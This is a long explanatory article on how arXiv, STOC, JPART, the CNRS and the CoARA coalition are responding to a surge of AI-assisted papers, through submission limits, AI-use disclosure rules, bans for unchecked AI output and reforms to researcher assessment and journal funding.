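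In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, unless they had already passed peer review. A language model can write a passable version of either without running an experiment or proving anything. 404 Media reported that a surge in AI-generated work had prompted the change. The Decoder notes that arXiv did not consider this a new rule, because it had never officially accepted such papers and moderators had let them in at their discretion. arXiv may extend the restriction to other fields if they have the same problem.

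The rule moves the checking from arXiv's volunteers to peer reviewers, who are at least as busy. It also delays honest authors, whose position papers on current disputes may be out of date by the time a journal accepts them. Less honest authors can get around the rule by adding a small experiment to a survey and submitting it as research.

In January 2026, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. According to Gault, an academic email address had previously been enough. The Next Web says the aim is to reduce submissions from accounts opened solely to post AI-generated papers. The requirement is hardest on newcomers without contacts, and it does not apply to people who already have accounts. Paper mills could also sell endorsements.

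The October 2026 limit allows each person to submit two papers per calendar month. A ceiling dating from 2024 allows each person three active submissions at once. Boboris calls the new limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and works out how many papers an author with AI tools can reasonably submit. Before AI, moderators only had to restrain the few people who submitted far more than anyone could plausibly write.

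闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, explains that a rejected paper still uses up one of the month's two places, because moderators had to look at it. An author who withdraws a paper before arXiv announces it gets the place back. All subject categories share the same limit, and arXiv makes no exception for conference deadlines.

Avasthi objects that honest researchers are being restricted because arXiv hasn't built the necessary moderation tools. Examples include a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years' work, and a student who wants to post several thesis chapters. The laboratory can easily have a co-author submit the third paper, but the student may have to wait. Avasthi would rather arXiv quickly accept papers that come with raw data, code and a record of how the work developed, and hold the others for closer review. That would suit experiments and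 data analysis better than pure theory, where researchers may have little to attach besides the argument.

Cutts reports that OSF Preprints, a general server run by the Center for Open Science, paused submissions indefinitely in August 2025.

### Can a limit per person hold?

arXiv counts a paper only against the person who submits it. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by having different co-authors do the submitting. Avasthi points out that a paper mill can do the same.

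The *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* (JPART) chose a stricter method. It received 45 to 50 manuscripts a month when its current editors took over in autumn 2023, and 119 in April 2026. Under a one-year pilot that JPART (2026) began in July, a manuscript counts towards every listed author's limit. From 2027, an author may submit three manuscripts a year, or only two if the editors desk-reject both. The editors write that "the journal system is going to collapse" if growth continues at this rate and nothing else changes, which is closer to Clubic's headline than what the CNRS said.

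STOC, the theoretical computer science conference, also counts every listed author and allows each person five submissions. The table shows how many papers a team of five could submit under each rule.

| Outlet | Limit per person | If all five are named on every paper | If each paper names only one of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv | 2 a month, submitter only | 10 a month | 10 a month |
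| STOC | 5 per conference | 5 | 25 |
| JPART | 3 a year | 3 | 15 |

On arXiv, the five can post 120 papers a year without breaking the rule. The limits at STOC and JPART are much tighter, but only if teams list their authors honestly. If a team leaves a colleague's name off a paper, that colleague can submit one more, so these limits give teams a reason to hide contributors. A useful side effect is that senior researchers who lend their names to papers they barely worked on now use up one of their own submissions on each.

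Supervisors are in a harder position. A supervisor who co-writes one paper with each of four doctoral students reaches JPART's annual limit after submitting the first three, or after the first two if the editors desk-reject both. The fourth student has to wait until January, leave out the supervisor's name or submit to another journal, which shifts the reviewing work to that journal's reviewers.

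Limits on submissions per person are least effective against paper mills. A mill can sell authorship of each paper to different customers, many of whom need only one or two publications, so none of them comes near the limit. The rule mainly restrains people who submit many papers under their own names.

There may be too few of those people for the limits to reduce the total. The first 24 papers on STOC's public list average 2.3 authors. If that holds for all 1,665, the list names about 3,900 authors, counting repeats, and fewer than 800 people could account for all of them without exceeding the limit of five papers each. The limit would therefore have allowed far more papers than STOC received.

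According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and perhaps many more without new policies. Even with the policies, it received more than it had expected. Submissions to STOC roughly doubled, while two similar conferences, SODA and ITCS, had recently grown by 50% and 66%. The limit may still have had some effect, because STOC's deadline was probably the latest of the three, when AI tools were at their best. But there is no sign of a large effect, and arXiv's submissions also rose in the first month of its limit.

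### Making authors explain themselves

STOC's 99-member committee always meant to combine the limit with other measures. It worried that authors could now use AI to solve an important open problem without understanding the problem, the field or the solution. Such authors would give poor talks at a conference that exists partly so researchers can meet and learn from each other. The committee therefore voted to name authors, publish every submission and require a video, policies it calls experiments.

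Because submissions are public, authors cannot send in a rushed draft unnoticed, and reviewers can put a paper into a language model without breaching confidentiality. STOC originally told authors to post their papers on arXiv before the 2 November deadline, which would have clashed with arXiv's own limit. A lone author with five papers ready on 1 October could have posted two that month and two more on 1 November, but would have missed the deadline with the fifth. In the end, STOC's organisers posted the papers themselves.

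The videos run for 20 to 30 minutes. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* requires an author to appear on screen and present the work in person, but allows AI to help with the slides and editing. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers do not have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

This is much more work for authors than for reviewers. Watching every video once would take about 690 hours, or seven hours for each committee member. Someone with five papers and no co-authors has to record about two hours of talks, which is reasonable for a person who did the work but a real obstacle for one who generated it with AI.

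The video is a weaker test than the interviews that Nihar Shah held with authors at *TMLR*, because nobody interrupts to ask what a symbol means. Only one author has to appear, and that person could rehearse an explanation from a chatbot. The rule about poor talks may also hurt authors who speak English badly, who are also the people language models help most with writing. A conference has some reason to reject a correct proof that nobody can present, but a journal would have much less.

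### Declaring the use of AI

The CNRS does not object to authors using AI if they disclose it, and it holds them responsible for the result. Authors must decide which uses are worth declaring, so disclosure depends on their honesty.

In November 2026, Section 2 of France's National Committee for Scientific Research recommended that researchers and job candidates declare their use of generative AI. They should first describe how they use it in their research, or state that they do not, and then add a short statement for each paper they submit for evaluation. They should explain in detail any use that shapes the research, such as analysing data, producing a proof or looking for new questions, but need only briefly mention translating, editing or even drafting the first version of a paper. Candidates should also say whether they used AI for the application itself.

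The panel promises neither to penalise nor to encourage the use of AI, but its members have unanimously promised never to use generative AI themselves in their work for the committee, including Emmy, a tool that the CNRS provides. STOC, by contrast, lets its reviewers use language models and asks them to describe how they did so.

The rules also differ on which uses of AI are minor enough to leave undisclosed. An author who asks a chatbot to reword a few sentences for clarity should mention it to Section 2, but STOC doesn't require disclosure of such edits. Someone who submits to several outlets can therefore follow one rule and break another, and a paper without a declaration may still have involved AI.

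For a study in *PNAS*, Yongyuan He and Yi Bu examined 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that about 0.1% declared AI use. If AI had helped with only one paper in ten, authors would have declared 1% of cases. He and Bu also found that AI-assisted writing had grown at about the same rate in journals with AI policies as in those without.

The second finding is only weak evidence against the policies, because most of them require disclosure and do not forbid AI, so there was no strong reason to expect them to slow its spread. Journals also exempt some minor uses from disclosure, but that can hardly explain a disclosure rate of 0.1%. More likely, researchers keep quiet because declaring AI use may put off a reviewer, while hiding it carries almost no risk, since nobody can prove that a model wrote a fluent paragraph.

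By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI, according to *Quanta Magazine*'s *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). That is a large improvement on one in a thousand, although the two figures are not directly comparable. They cover different fields and periods, and the *PNAS* papers mostly predate AI agents that can do research.

Mathematicians probably have less to lose by disclosing AI use, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who or what found it, and readers can check it for themselves. An AI contribution may even make a paper more interesting. A biologist who admits that a chatbot wrote the discussion section gains nothing and may make readers doubt the data. If that explanation is right, journals will get more declarations by making it safe to disclose AI use, as Section 2 has tried to do, than by adding another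 paragraph to their instructions for authors.

### The one-year ban

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who then chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who submit AI output without checking it. arXiv bans them for a year and afterwards accepts their papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them first. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence". Dietterich's examples, quoted by 404 Media, include invented references, a chatbot's offer to change its summary, and a table with a note to fill in the real numbers. A section chair has to confirm the evidence, and the author can appeal.

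Under this standard, arXiv does not have to decide whether AI wrote a well-edited paper, which is the hardest question. It uses an algorithm to find suspect papers but requires visible proof before punishing anyone. Leftover chatbot text is very strong evidence of AI use. An invented reference is slightly weaker evidence, because an author may have copied it from another paper without using AI. It proves only that the author did not check the source.

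The penalty seems milder in practice than Dietterich announced. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv requires peer-reviewed work from returning authors only in some cases, depending on the offence. After three such papers, it typically lifts the restriction.

Co-authors normally share the blame, but only if they agreed to be listed, because people sometimes add names without permission. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would ask the collaboration to find and punish the person responsible, and might also suspend that person, but would not suspend everyone. Sigurðsson said arXiv has already had several cases of people, including non-members, submitting a paper in a collaboration's name without clearance.

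Reese Richardson, who studies research fraud, doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he points out that staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If 1% of 40,000 monthly submissions contained an invented reference, arXiv would have about 4,800 cases a year. At two hours each, these would occupy six people full time. If arXiv pursues only a few, Richardson argues, authors will have little reason to change.

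He may be too pessimistic about authors who depend on arXiv. Suppose a ban would be as bad for such an author as losing 200 hours of work, and checking 50 references takes 100 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile if skipping it brings more than about a 0.8% risk of a ban. At the error rate that researchers found for GPT-4o, there is nearly a 90% chance that at least one of ten references copied from a chatbot is made up. arXiv would therefore need to ban only about one in a hundred authors who copy references this way to make checking worthwhile, as long as authors know the risk.

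The ban is a weaker deterrent for somebody who needs a single publication and never plans to use arXiv again. Anna Abalkina, who tracks the trade in authorship, told Times Higher Education that the ban is aimed mainly at paper mills. It may well hamper mills that post preprints to gather citations, but a mill can avoid the ban by deleting the chatbot's comments and running a reference checker before submitting. The Next Web notes that the rule cannot catch fabricated data or plausible false claims. Sigurðsson expects detection tools to be useful only briefly too, because AI keeps changing and users adapt to whatever arXiv does.

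### Refusing AI, or refusing bad papers

Some researchers think that disclosure rules and bans on careless use are too lenient. In November 2026, several hundred scientists published a text in the news outlet Mediapart calling on French doctoral schools to forbid the use of generative AI in writing theses. La Relève et La Peste's *Des centaines de scientifiques appellent au boycott de l’IA générative* (2026) describes this as a boycott, although the demand covers only thesis writing.

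They mainly argue that a doctorate should teach research skills, which students will not acquire if a machine does the writing. They also object to the use of copyrighted works to train AI, the water and electricity that data centres consume, the treatment of workers who label data, and the politics of the leaders of large technology companies. In research, they already see weak arguments, invented references and a rapid rise in submissions.

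The argument about training is the most relevant to theses, and it applies even if the AI's text is excellent. Students learn to build an argument partly by writing a thesis, so a polished chapter has failed if its author learned nothing from producing it. The objections about energy, labour and politics apply to all uses of generative AI, and a ban limited to theses would do little to address them.

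A ban would be hard to enforce, though. Examiners at a thesis defence can find out whether a student understands the work, but not whether a chatbot improved the sentences, so dishonest students could ignore the rule. Students writing in a second language would lose the most, because chatbots give them useful help with editing. If doctoral schools still wanted to protect the training, they could require students to explain their reasoning in person, which would not depend on detecting AI.

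The political scientist Kevin Munger argued in December 2026 that editors should reject papers for poor quality. Unlike a rule about AI, this approach doesn't require a detector or an admission from the author, and editors cannot wrongly accuse anyone of using a chatbot. They can also reject a worthless paper that a person wrote unaided and give fair consideration to a good paper by someone who used AI. But someone still has to read each paper closely enough to judge its quality, and arXiv and JPART introduced their limits because they were running short of people to do that.

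## Changing how researchers are assessed and how journals are paid

The CNRS also wants people to judge research by reading it, starting with the committees that decide careers. If publishing more papers no longer helps researchers get promoted, they have less reason to write papers that add little. The CNRS also supports journals whose income doesn't rise when they accept more papers.

### Forty points and an explanation

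Assessment and promotion files used to contain endless lists of publications that emphasised the best-rated journals, according to CNRS's *A day of exchanges on the assessment of scientists*. In *Évaluation individuelle et Science ouverte* (2019), the CNRS asked every section of the National Committee, the panels that evaluate its researchers, to add four principles to its criteria. Schuhl summarises them in his slides:

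- Committees judge the results themselves, not the reputation of the journal.
- Researchers explain the scope and impact of each output they cite and what they personally contributed. They don't need to list everything.
- Data, computer code and preprints count as well as articles.
- Everything a researcher cites must be in HAL, France's national open archive, or in another open archive.

Researchers also divide forty points among five kinds of activity to describe their own work, and write a narrative section explaining their choices.

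In this invented example, a chemist who develops sensors for polluted water is applying for promotion from the normal to the senior class of *chargé de recherche*, the CNRS's junior research rank. The table compares her allocation with the real averages for 2022 to 2024 from Schuhl's slides.

| Activity | Invented chemist | Average candidate | Average promoted candidate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
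| Advancing science | 13 | 15.2 | 15.4 |
| Training, teaching and sharing knowledge | 10 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Innovation and transfer | 6 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Management and collective duties | 7 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| Moves between places, fields or roles | 4 | 4.6 | 4.5 |

In her narrative, the chemist explains the six points for innovation by describing a water company's trial of her sensor. For her scientific work, she cites two papers, a dataset and a program. One of the papers has eight authors, so she says she designed the sensor and a colleague ran the field tests. A committee member can open the paper in HAL to check whether it supports her account.

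This format removes much of the reward for splitting a study into several papers. If the chemist may cite only five outputs, she would use three of them on a single advance by citing three papers on the same sensor.

Successful and unsuccessful candidates distribute their points in almost the same way, so the points do not act as marks, and no particular allocation wins promotion. The largest difference is among senior researchers, where those promoted gave slightly more points to management. For promotion between the first two classes of research director, successful candidates gave it 10.9 points, compared with 10.0 for all candidates.

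Schuhl says the sections are now convinced they assess people better. His figures can't confirm this, because the averages would look the same if committees ignored the points and counted papers as before. A better test would compare the publication records of people promoted before and after the reform.

### What the committees do with it

The CNRS can ask the National Committee's sections to change their criteria, but the sections decide. In slides on the reform, Bauin (2023) describes the committee as jealous of its autonomy and says this is where everything gets complicated.

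The criteria vary by section. C3N's *Section 24*, on a website for the National Committee's panels, says the section considers whether researchers prefer non-profit or community journals to predatory ones, and links to a list of recommended journals. C3N's *Section 31* asks for a 30-page file, including an activity report of at most 15 pages, and says the section will consider the quality and originality of the results.

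CNRS's *Critères d’évaluation Section 43 du Comité national* (2026) is more traditional. The section considers various kinds of publication but gives "central attention" to selectively peer-reviewed ones, such as articles in nationally and internationally recognised journals. This preference is understandable because a journal's reviewers may know a narrow topic better than anyone on the committee. But it also keeps the journal's name important, whereas the CNRS tells its researchers that leaving assessment mainly to publishers would be the exact opposite of its open science policy.

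### Paying for journals without paying per paper

In April 2022, the CNRS began encouraging its scientists to stop paying to be published. In a 2023 training session, Bauin anticipated that they would ask how they would be assessed. On his slide, he answered only that things were changing and that they should stay vigilant.

Reforms to researcher assessment and journal funding depend on each other, because a researcher will hesitate to publish in a free journal if the next committee to assess them prefers an expensive one. Shawrav (2026) argues in *From interdependent movements to shared action* that neither reform can work alone and that the organisations behind them should coordinate.

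The CNRS supports three ways to make papers free to read without charging authors. The table compares them with APCs.

| Route | Who pays | What the publisher gains by accepting one more paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| APC | The author, funder or institution, for each article | A fee |
| Deposit in HAL | Libraries pay for the journal, and public bodies fund the archive | The same as without the deposit |
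| Diamond open access | Institutions fund the journal | No extra income, but more work |
| Subscribe-to-Open | Subscribing libraries | No extra income that year |

Depositing papers in HAL is the easiest requirement to enforce. According to Schuhl (2021), in 2019 the CNRS began using only HAL to fill in the publication lists in researchers' annual activity reports, and it extended the rule to full texts in 2020. The CNRS says nearly all its researchers' publications are now open access. This helps readers, but libraries still need subscriptions for everyone else's work, and researchers still have the same reasons to write too many papers.

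Diamond journals change the publisher's incentive more. Suppose a diamond journal has €60,000 a year, and spends €100 on handling each submission and another €400 on publishing each accepted paper. With 200 submissions, it can publish 100 papers. If submissions double and its budget doesn't, handling them costs €40,000 and leaves enough to publish only 50. An APC journal in the same position could cover the extra cost by accepting more papers.

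A diamond journal has a financial reason to be selective, but it is also very vulnerable to a surge in AI-written submissions, because authors pay nothing to submit and its supporting institutions must fund any additional editors. Diamond funding does not reduce overproduction unless authors also stop benefiting from surplus papers.

Schuhl (2023) lists several places to publish for free, including journals on the French platforms Episciences and Centre Mersenne. Peer Community In, a non-profit organisation, separates review from journals. Its volunteer editors arrange public reviews of preprints and recommend the good ones. Authors can then stop there or publish in a journal.

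Under Subscribe-to-Open, libraries keep paying for subscriptions, and everyone can read the journal if subscriptions reach a minimum level set by the publisher. Otherwise it stays behind a paywall. Suppose 200 libraries subscribe and the threshold is 180. If ten cancel, the journal still opens and those ten read it for free, but if 25 cancel, it stays closed and those 25 lose access.

The threshold therefore discourages cancellations only when the number of subscriptions is close to it. A library that expects 199 others to pay can safely cancel, at least once. Publishers using this model also keep the usual subscription incentive to grow before the next renewal.

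### Giving up the databases

The CNRS stopped subscribing to Elsevier's database Scopus on 1 January 2024 and ended its access to Clarivate's Web of Science on 1 January 2026. Web of Science cost €1.4 million a year, almost half of what the CNRS spent on article processing charges in 2020. Schuhl said the money would go to open science, according to the CNRS.

The second cancellation also covered Journal Citation Reports, where Clarivate publishes impact factors. The CNRS now recommends OpenAlex, a free database that includes more journals and better represents languages other than English.

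Switching from Web of Science to OpenAlex saves money and makes a political point, but it won't by itself stop committees from relying on metrics, because journals advertise their impact factors and anyone can compute an h-index from OpenAlex. OpenAlex also covers more journals, probably including more bad ones, so using its counts might make it easier for researchers to benefit from weak papers.

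How a metric is used matters more than the metric itself. CoARA France's *Café CoARA* (2026), the announcement of a talk by the research engineer Abdelghani Maddi, invokes Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for improving it. Maddi wanted to ask how much weight metrics should have in decisions, not to reject them.

### Has French output stopped growing?

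Cabanac says most countries have kept publishing more each year since the CNRS reform, but France has not. He acknowledges this could mean France is falling behind, but prefers to see it as resistance to "the frenzy of low-impact scientific publications". The CNRS article gives no figures, starting year or database for his claim.

The year the plateau began matters because the reform came in stages. The September article dates the reform from 2019, while Antoine Petit, then head of the CNRS, dated it from 2021. Schuhl's slides date the redesign of evaluation files to 2023 and of recruitment files to 2024, although candidates for promotion were already allocating points in 2022. Since research often takes years to appear in print, the reform could not explain a plateau that began around 2019. A plateau that began in 2024 would fit better but would be very short.

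The CNRS also employs only some of France's researchers. Suppose its researchers contribute to half of all French papers, and the number of other French papers grows by 5% a year, roughly the world rate. For the national total to stay flat over five years, the number of papers involving CNRS researchers would have to fall by more than a quarter. A change in assessment might cause so large a drop, but it should then be visible in the CNRS's own publication lists.

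Other explanations are at least as plausible:

- **Staffing:** A country that hires 30% more researchers can publish 30% more papers without anyone working differently. The fair comparison is papers per researcher.
- **Funding:** Laboratories with less money run fewer experiments. That would produce the same flat line as restraint, but for a much worse reason.
- **Choice of journal:** French authors may have left fast-growing publishers such as MDPI, whose output later fell. That could slow the national total, whether they left because of the reform or because of the journals' reputation.
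- **Database coverage:** Selective indexes drop and add journals, so a national total can change when authors' behaviour doesn't. HAL would be misleading in the opposite direction, because the CNRS's deposit rules increased the number of papers in the archive even if researchers wrote no more.

A convincing test of Cabanac's reading would compare papers per researcher at the CNRS and at similar institutions that kept their old rules, starting several years before 2019. It would also check whether any decline was mainly in minor papers and studies split across several papers. Without that comparison, the reading is a hopeful guess, and a flat total could equally reflect a decline in French research.

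### One country and a coalition

Lucienne Letellier has good reason to doubt that one French organisation can do much alone. A young researcher on a temporary CNRS contract may next need a job in a country where hiring committees count papers, and a co-author abroad may insist on splitting a study into several papers even if the French author gains nothing from it.

The CNRS's response is to change assessment rules at many institutions at once. It was among the first organisations to sign the Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment, and it joined CoARA, the coalition that carries out the agreement, when the coalition launched in December 2022. CNRS's *Reforming scientific assessment* presents this as a continuation of its earlier policy. CoARA France counts 69 French signatories, including 41 universities and 11 research organisations, so the new approach could spread to many of the employers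 a CNRS researcher might move to.

The response is much weaker outside Europe. Three-quarters of the agreement's more than 970 signatories are European, leaving about 240 elsewhere. Some of the strongest evidence of formulaic papers and bought authorship comes from China, where a European agreement has little influence over hospital promotions.

It is also much easier for an organisation to sign than to change how it assesses researchers. Signatories promise to publish an action plan within a year, but CoARA's *Action Plans Analysis* recorded only 288 plans in June 2026, about three for every ten signatories. Some had joined too recently to owe a plan, and the count may miss plans posted outside the expected archive, but a gap this large suggests that many are late.

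An expert study for the European Commission looked at 263 of the plans and interviewed 15 signatories. SwissCore's *ARRA 3 years on* describes progress as "real but uneven". Universities dominate the membership. ERA Portal Austria's *Study shows growing progress on research assessment reform across Europe* (2026) notes that the study is a baseline, not an assessment of success or failure.

*Follow-up Report on the CoARA Action Plan of AQU Catalunya* (Torres-Solà, Arboix Codina and Gisbert Cervera, 2026), published by Catalonia's university quality agency, reports that the agency met 86% of its objectives in the first year, helped by new criteria for accrediting academic staff. This is good evidence that an agency can rewrite its rules quickly. But the CNRS's argument depends on researchers then publishing fewer or better papers, which the 86% figure doesn't measure.

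### What the Paris conference decided

The CNRS wrote that coalition members would use the conference of 7 and 8 September 2026 to define CoARA's next phase, from 2027 to 2030. They discussed that phase but apparently made no binding decisions. CoARA (2026) says that more than 130 people exchanged lessons and "set the stage" for the next phase, but mentions no vote or adopted plan. LaLIST's *Conference : Faire avancer la réforme* (2026) likewise describes a first in-person meeting of CoARA's communities to take stock of progress.

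The agenda was mostly about implementation. CoARA's *Conference Programme Schedule* (2026) includes a session on how national groups could close the "implementation gap" and a 70-minute panel on the coalition's future. David Chavalarias of the CNRS presented an analysis of the action plans, using text-mining software developed there.

CoARA's members are due to elect a new chair and seven other board members at its General Assembly on 9 December. CoARA (2026) lists 36 candidates, but only one for chair, Jan-Ingvar Jönsson of Linköping University. Vincent Larivière, who told the CNRS that overproduction is a political problem, is standing for a seat on the board.

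### The publishers' alternative

Publishers would rather keep journals and check papers more carefully. Elsevier's Olivier Dumon told the CNRS meeting in November 2025 that his company had invested $20 million in research integrity and expanded the team responsible from two people in 2023 to 120. He also praised an AI tool that finds suitable reviewers, so that editors no longer have to rely on people they know.

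A team of this size can do things that a volunteer reviewer cannot, such as comparing images across thousands of manuscripts or tracing a group of authors who review each other's work. It can also act now, without waiting for hundreds of universities to rewrite their promotion rules. But Dumon measured only what Elsevier spends. Judging the team's results would require knowing how many bad papers it stops, how many it misses and how many honest authors it delays.

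The investment is also small compared with publishing income. A publisher charging the median open-access fee would collect $20 million from about 6,900 articles.

Denis Bourguet, who co-founded Peer Community In, objected at the same meeting that publishers now accept more articles for economic reasons. Lionel Maurel of the CNRS added that publishers sell prestige, which they can price with little regard to the cost of the service. Both men promote alternatives to commercial publishing, but the conflict of interest they describe is real. A publisher that charges article processing charges (APCs) pays the salaries of its integrity team and loses a fee when that team rejects a doubtful paper.

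Still, publishers don't profit from every paper they accept. A publisher that fears a scandal like Wiley's at Hindawi has good reason to pay for checks. But that fear works best against obvious fraud. It gives a publisher little reason to reject an honest but trivial paper, which brings in a fee and will never cause a scandal.

Emmanuelle Jannès-Ober, who represented French public publishers, proposed that journals publish signed reviews so that committees can give researchers credit for them. At present, a researcher who spends a week reviewing manuscripts has little to put in a promotion file. Her proposal would fit the CNRS's reform, which makes surplus papers less valuable. Crediting reviews could also increase the number of people willing to review the remaining papers.

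### Can AI write the narrative?

A chatbot can write a career narrative more easily than a research paper, because it needs only a publication list and an instruction to stress originality and leadership. Committees that used to rely too much on journal names could now overvalue fluent self-promotion instead, although polished prose is no longer a sign of careful work.

The risk is greatest for claims that nobody can check, such as "My work transformed the field", which is easy to write with or without AI. Committee members can check a statement that the chemist designed the sensor and a colleague tested it by consulting the paper, the dataset or the colleague. The requirement to deposit every cited output in an open archive therefore does more than the narrative to protect the process, provided that committee members open the files.

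Committee members may not have time to read the papers themselves. If a section of 20 people assesses 120 files of 30 pages each, with two readers per file, each member has to read 360 pages before opening any papers. Members would clearly be tempted to ask a chatbot for summaries, so Section 2's promise not to use generative AI in its committee work is more than a formality.

Even so, rewarding a narrative is safer than rewarding a publication count. A researcher who wants a longer publication list can use AI to produce 20 more papers, each of which takes up editors' and reviewers' time and may be cited in other work. If a researcher uses AI to exaggerate a narrative, the exaggeration is confined to one file that goes to one committee.
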